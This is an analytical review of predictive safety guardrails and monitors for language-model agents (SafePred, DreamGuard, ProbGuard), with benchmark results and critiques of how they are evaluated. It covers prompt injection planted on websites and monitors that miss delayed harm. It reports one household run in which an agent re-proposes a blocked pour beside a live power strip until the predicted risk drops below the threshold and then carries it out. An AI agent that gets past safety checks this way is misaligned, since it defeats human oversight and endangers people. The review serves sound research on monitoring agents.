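The state of a language-model agent consists of its transcript, which records everything it has read and done, and the computer system it acts on. The transcript is made up of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a transcript of 1,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, compared with about 10³⁰⁸ memory settings for the Atari console. There are also too many possible actions for a look-ahead to try them all, even for one step, because a tool call with 20 tokens of free text can take 10¹⁰⁰ forms.

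Nobody has a transition model for this system either. A program can copy a disk and test a command on the copy, but it can't copy a website that someone else runs or a colleague who receives an email. A designer can run elimination passes only after reducing the state to a few facts, as Baheri and Wei did for their certificates. Most guardrails instead use a model to predict the consequences of the proposed action.

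### Asking a language model to predict harm

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent setting up a Python project. To get the code running, the agent changes the version of Python that the operating system uses. The project now works, but the package manager and other services that need the old version break, and repairing them may require reinstalling the system. A guardrail that checks only the immediate effects of an action would probably classify the change as a harmless upgrade.

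SafePred uses a large language model as a world model, which predicts what an action will do. The model receives a text description of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the plan, up to seven recent steps and a list of safety policies. It writes a short-term prediction of how the screen will change and a long-term prediction of whether the action will advance the task, create an obstacle or do something irreversible. It also names any policies the action would violate, and a fixed rule turns these violations into a risk score.

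If the score is too high, SafePred blocks the action and sends the agent the reason and a suggested alternative. The agent revises its plan and proposes another action, which SafePred also checks. The number of attempts is limited, and the published algorithm does not specify what the agent should do if they all fail.

The long-term prediction has no fixed horizon h. Chen and colleagues consider step-by-step prediction unreliable, so the model predicts the rest of the task all at once. This prediction describes what is likely to happen, whereas a robust test would have to cover every outcome still considered possible.

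#### Compliance and task success

The tests of SafePred used GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the predictor. The 100 tasks from the OS-Harm benchmark involve ordinary desktop software, and the danger comes from either an attacker's planted instructions or the agent's own mistakes. The 84 tasks from WASP involve instructions planted on websites. A language model judged whether each run complied with the policies. HarmonyGuard, the strongest competing method on WASP, gives feedback but evaluates each action only from the current state.

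| Guardrail | OS-Harm: compliant | OS-Harm: successful | WASP: compliant | WASP: successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

Most of this improvement concerns immediate risks. Chen and colleagues classify all the WASP tasks as short-term and only 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as long-term. On those 44, the agent complied in 41 without a guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred, so the evidence that SafePred prevents delayed harm comes from three tasks. With the general safety prompt, the agent also complied in all 44 but completed only one task. Removing the long-term prediction from SafePred reduced compliance to about 41.

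The paper's table gives a success rate of 35 per cent on the long-term tasks, but this repeats the figure for the whole benchmark. The other results imply 11 successes out of 44 (25 per cent), compared with 10 without a guardrail.

The results depended heavily on which model made the predictions. With the two best models, compliance on OS-Harm was 98 or 99 per cent and success was 35 or 38 per cent. With the other four, compliance was between 92 and 94 per cent and success between 19 and 24 per cent, about the same as without a guardrail. Chen and colleagues found that weaker models often mistook reasonable exploration for danger. One of the four was a small model they had trained on about 1,400 predictions by larger models. The training examples came from OS-Harm itself, so this model may do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

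SafePred also increased the average number of tokens per task from about 133,000 to 248,000 and tripled the running time.

### Whether more use of predictions means more safety

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared three agent setups. The first had no predictor. In the second, the agent could ask for a prediction and could ignore it. In the third, a guardrail checked the agent's proposed actions and blocked those with a high predicted risk. The same language model usually served as both agent and predictor.

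HarnessAudit is a set of digital workflows. Its safety score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the agent keeps to permitted tools, files and information flows. IS-Bench is a set of simulated household tasks, and its figures below are the percentage of runs in which the agent both completed the task and passed the safety checks.

| Model | HarnessAudit: none | Optional | Compulsory | IS-Bench: none | Optional | Compulsory |
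|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

Compulsory checks raised the HarnessAudit safety score for all four models but lowered task completion for three of them, by up to 8.4 points. On IS-Bench, the checks increased safe successes only for Gemini. They used 6.3 times as many tokens as running without prediction on HarnessAudit and 3.2 times as many on IS-Bench.

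Some of the differences did not come from predictions. GPT-5.6-Terra never used the optional predictor on IS-Bench, yet its rate of safe success was 5.5 points lower when the predictor was available. Chance or the presence of an extra tool could explain the drop. On HarnessAudit, three sets of Qwen runs without a predictor scored between 76.8 and 78.8, so Gemini's gain of 2.7 points there is also weak evidence that predictions help.

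#### Changing what the agent is told

In another test on HarnessAudit, Zhao and colleagues replaced the compulsory check's explanation with irrelevant text but left its decision to block or allow unchanged. Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. For Qwen, blocking seems to have provided the protection, while the explanation helped it finish the task. Gemini did worse on both measures without a useful explanation.

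Reversing the predictions, so that the guardrail blocked actions it should have allowed and vice versa, raised Qwen's safety score to 90.1 and lowered its completion score to 13.7. The safety score can rise this way because an agent that gets almost nothing done has few opportunities to break a rule.

Another test replaced the predictor with a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment in which a program carries out the proposed action and checks the result. This is close to an exact one-step look-ahead. Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4, but the scores of Qwen and GLM fell slightly, so wrong next-step predictions are unlikely to explain most of the remaining violations for those two. Other possible causes include harm more than one step ahead, gaps in the safety checks and poor choices by the agent after an action is blocked.

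In one household run, an agent proposed pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and advised switching off the strip, but the simulator did not allow this. The agent proposed pouring again. The danger had not changed, but the predictor now gave a risk of 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, so the agent poured the water.

#### Missed risks at longer horizons

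To test the predictions separately, Zhao and colleagues gave seven models the beginning of a recorded run and asked whether a particular step would break a rule. At h = 1 that step was the proposed action, and at h = 6 it was the fifth action after the proposed one. The horizons went up to six on HarnessAudit and up to three on IS-Bench.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure here. If five steps in every hundred are risky, a model that never warns is 95 per cent accurate but misses every risk. At horizons beyond h = 1, several models missed many more risks, although their accuracy changed little.

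At h = 1 on HarnessAudit, Qwen3.5-27B missed the fewest risks and had the smallest share of false alarms among its warnings when it received the full task rules and judged the step directly. It missed a larger share of risks at every later horizon than at h = 1, whichever rules and method it used. Predicting the intervening steps one by one gave higher accuracy at h = 6 than judging that step directly, but missed more risks.

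The decline was not universal. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, detected a fairly stable share of risks when it judged each step directly, and some results on IS-Bench improved again at later horizons. The task is difficult partly because the predictor must predict both the agent's next actions and the environment's responses. Errors can also compound when it predicts step by step, as they do in learned models of robots.

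### A smaller model trained on labelled runs

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids querying a large language model about every action. A language model with 4 billion parameters, used without further training, converts the task, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. A much smaller network combines these with a fixed-size summary of the run so far, so it does not have to reprocess a growing transcript.

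The network predicts what the summary will be after the proposed action and derives two scores from that prediction. One estimates whether the action would cause immediate harm, and the other, called prefix risk, estimates whether the run is heading towards harm. In one example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and then creates a public link. Each step looks routine, but together they expose confidential data.

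Training has two stages. The network first learns to predict a numerical representation of the next observation. It then learns the two scores from runs in which the first hazardous step has a label. For a step that comes d steps before the hazard, the target for the prefix risk is

exp(−(d − 1)/1.5), for d up to 3.

This gives targets of 1, 0.51 and 0.26 for the three steps before the hazard, and zero for all earlier steps. DreamGuard smooths the prefix risk over recent steps, combines it with the immediate score, and interrupts the agent if the result exceeds a threshold. Lin and colleagues set the threshold using safe runs, so that only a chosen share of those runs should trigger an alarm.

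The table compares DreamGuard with SafePred on recorded runs from four benchmarks. "Caught" is the share of unsafe runs with at least one intervention or warning, and "false alarms" is the same share for safe runs.

| Benchmark | DreamGuard: caught | False alarms | Seconds per check | SafePred: caught | False alarms | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 0.027 | 37.0% | 44.4% | 7.7 |
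| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 0.034 | 33.5% | 5.1% | 8.0 |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 0.023 | 37.5% | 1.2% | 7.3 |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 0.016 | 14.7% | 30.8% | 19.4 |

DreamGuard was several hundred times faster than SafePred and caught far more unsafe runs. SafePred's results look much worse here than in its own tests, partly because the two sets of tests measure different things. SafePred can help an agent choose a better action during a live run, but on a recorded run it gets credit only for a warning.

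Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard and set its thresholds on SafetyDrift alone. The calibration is reliable only for runs that resemble those used to set the thresholds, which may explain why false alarms rose to 29.4 per cent on AgentDojo. SafetyDrift is also the only one of the four designed for delayed harm, and its test set seems small, since all the detection rates on it are multiples of 1/27. If it has only 27 unsafe runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for DreamGuard's detection rate extends down to 81 per cent.

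Without next-state prediction, DreamGuard still caught almost as many unsafe runs on ASSE-Security (76.1 per cent), but its false-alarm rate rose from 9.8 to 25.4 per cent.

In a live test with simulated tools, GPT-5.1 attempted 48 unsafe and 52 harmless tasks. DreamGuard raised the number of unsafe tasks handled safely from 9 to 35, while the number of harmless tasks completed fell from 49 to 47. With TS-Guard, which does not predict future states, GPT-5.1 handled 32 unsafe tasks safely and completed 47 harmless ones.

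### Calculating risk over hand-written states

SafePred and DreamGuard give scores that nobody has shown to be true probabilities of harm. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025; an earlier version was called Pro2Guard) calculates a probability, but over a much simpler description of the world. The designer chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and marks some combinations as unsafe.

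A program then records many runs and counts how often each combination follows another. In the household example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of them, or about 17 per cent. These frequencies give the transition probabilities of a Markov chain, which is like an MDP without a choice of action, because the probabilities already include the agent's habits. Standard software uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. If that probability is too low, for example 86 per cent when the designer requires 90, the monitor can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt.

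This calculation can cover an unlimited future, but it doesn't test whether a state belongs to a safe set. The robust recursion takes the minimum risk over all actions, whereas the Markov chain gives the risk if the agent keeps behaving as it did in the recorded runs. A state can have a high risk simply because this agent tends to forget the stove. If the developer replaces the language model, the probabilities may no longer apply. Baheri and Wei's certificate avoids that problem by assuming the worst permitted action.

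ProbGuard's usual method adds one imaginary observation to every transition the designer considers possible. If a state has ten recorded transitions and five possible successors, a successor that never occurred gets a probability of 1 in 15. This guards against harm that is missing from the records, provided the designer has thought of it. For driving, an accuracy guarantee with this method would have required far too much data, so Wang and colleagues used the observed frequencies instead, which give a probability of zero to any possible transition that never appeared in the records.

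The driving tests used a simulator and a conventional driving program, with only 30 recorded runs for each scenario, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is well below what a formal guarantee requires. In all seven scenarios, the monitor gave a warning before the violation. Warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead at the loosest threshold, which caused no false alarms, and 0.77 to 38.66 seconds ahead at the strictest.

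A warning before a collision can still come too late to prevent it. In one collision scenario, the loosest threshold gave 0.34 seconds' notice. The car in the earlier braking example needs 2.5 seconds to stop, so it would already be in an irrecoverable state unless it could avoid the collision another way. Judging whether a warning is early enough requires knowing the time needed to recover, which the tests did not measure.

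For household tasks, the monitored agent used GPT-4o-mini. Adding warnings to the prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent and kept task completion at 80 per cent of its original level. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94 per cent but lowered task completion further. Each check took less than 50 milliseconds.

### What the labels measure

None of these tests measures membership in a robust safe set. They answer other questions, which the table sets out.

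| Test | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| SafePred on OS-Harm and WASP | Did the agent comply with the policies during this run? |
| Predictions by horizon | Did a particular later step in the recording break a rule? |
| Sandbox check | Does this action break a rule immediately? |
| DreamGuard on recorded runs | Did the recorded run contain a hazardous step? |
| ProbGuard | How likely is this agent to reach an unsafe state if its habits stay the same? |

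The sandbox check comes closest because it examines an action's actual result, but it covers only one step and one response from the environment.

A recording shows only one way the run could have continued. Suppose an agent has prepared a report containing private data and publishes it at the next step. DreamGuard's training target for the preparation step is 1, the highest value, because harm followed. But the agent could have deleted the data or stopped. If stopping is safe, the state before publication belongs to the safe set, and a guardrail that matches the label perfectly falsely rejects it. On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard's successful early interventions came 3.6 steps before the hazard on average, so at least some came at steps where its own target for prefix risk was zero. The benchmark counts these interventions as successes because the run later became unsafe.

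Labels can also hide false acceptances. An agent may open a file that could contain a malicious instruction and happen to find none. The run is labeled safe even if the agent would have obeyed such an instruction and caused harm.

Zhao and colleagues' labels can also change from risky back to not risky as h increases. In their example, publishing private data at h = 3 counts as risky, but acknowledging the publication at h = 4 does not. This can't happen with an h-step safe set, because a state that fails a three-step test also fails every longer one.

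People also disagree about where harm begins. On the three benchmarks that Lin and colleagues had to label themselves, two reviewers chose exactly the same first hazardous step in 80 to 88 per cent of cases. In the Python example, if the designer labels any change to the system's version as unsafe, the harm is immediate and a one-step check could prevent it. If only a broken service counts as unsafe, the harm comes later and preventing it requires a longer look-ahead.

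One could test directly whether a state is in the safe set by restoring a saved copy of it and searching for a way to continue without harm. Finding one safe continuation would prove that harm was still avoidable under the responses the environment gave. Membership in the robust safe set would require a policy that stays safe under every response the designer considers possible. A failed search would prove nothing unless it had ruled out every alternative, which is impractical when a single tool call can take 10¹⁰⁰ forms.
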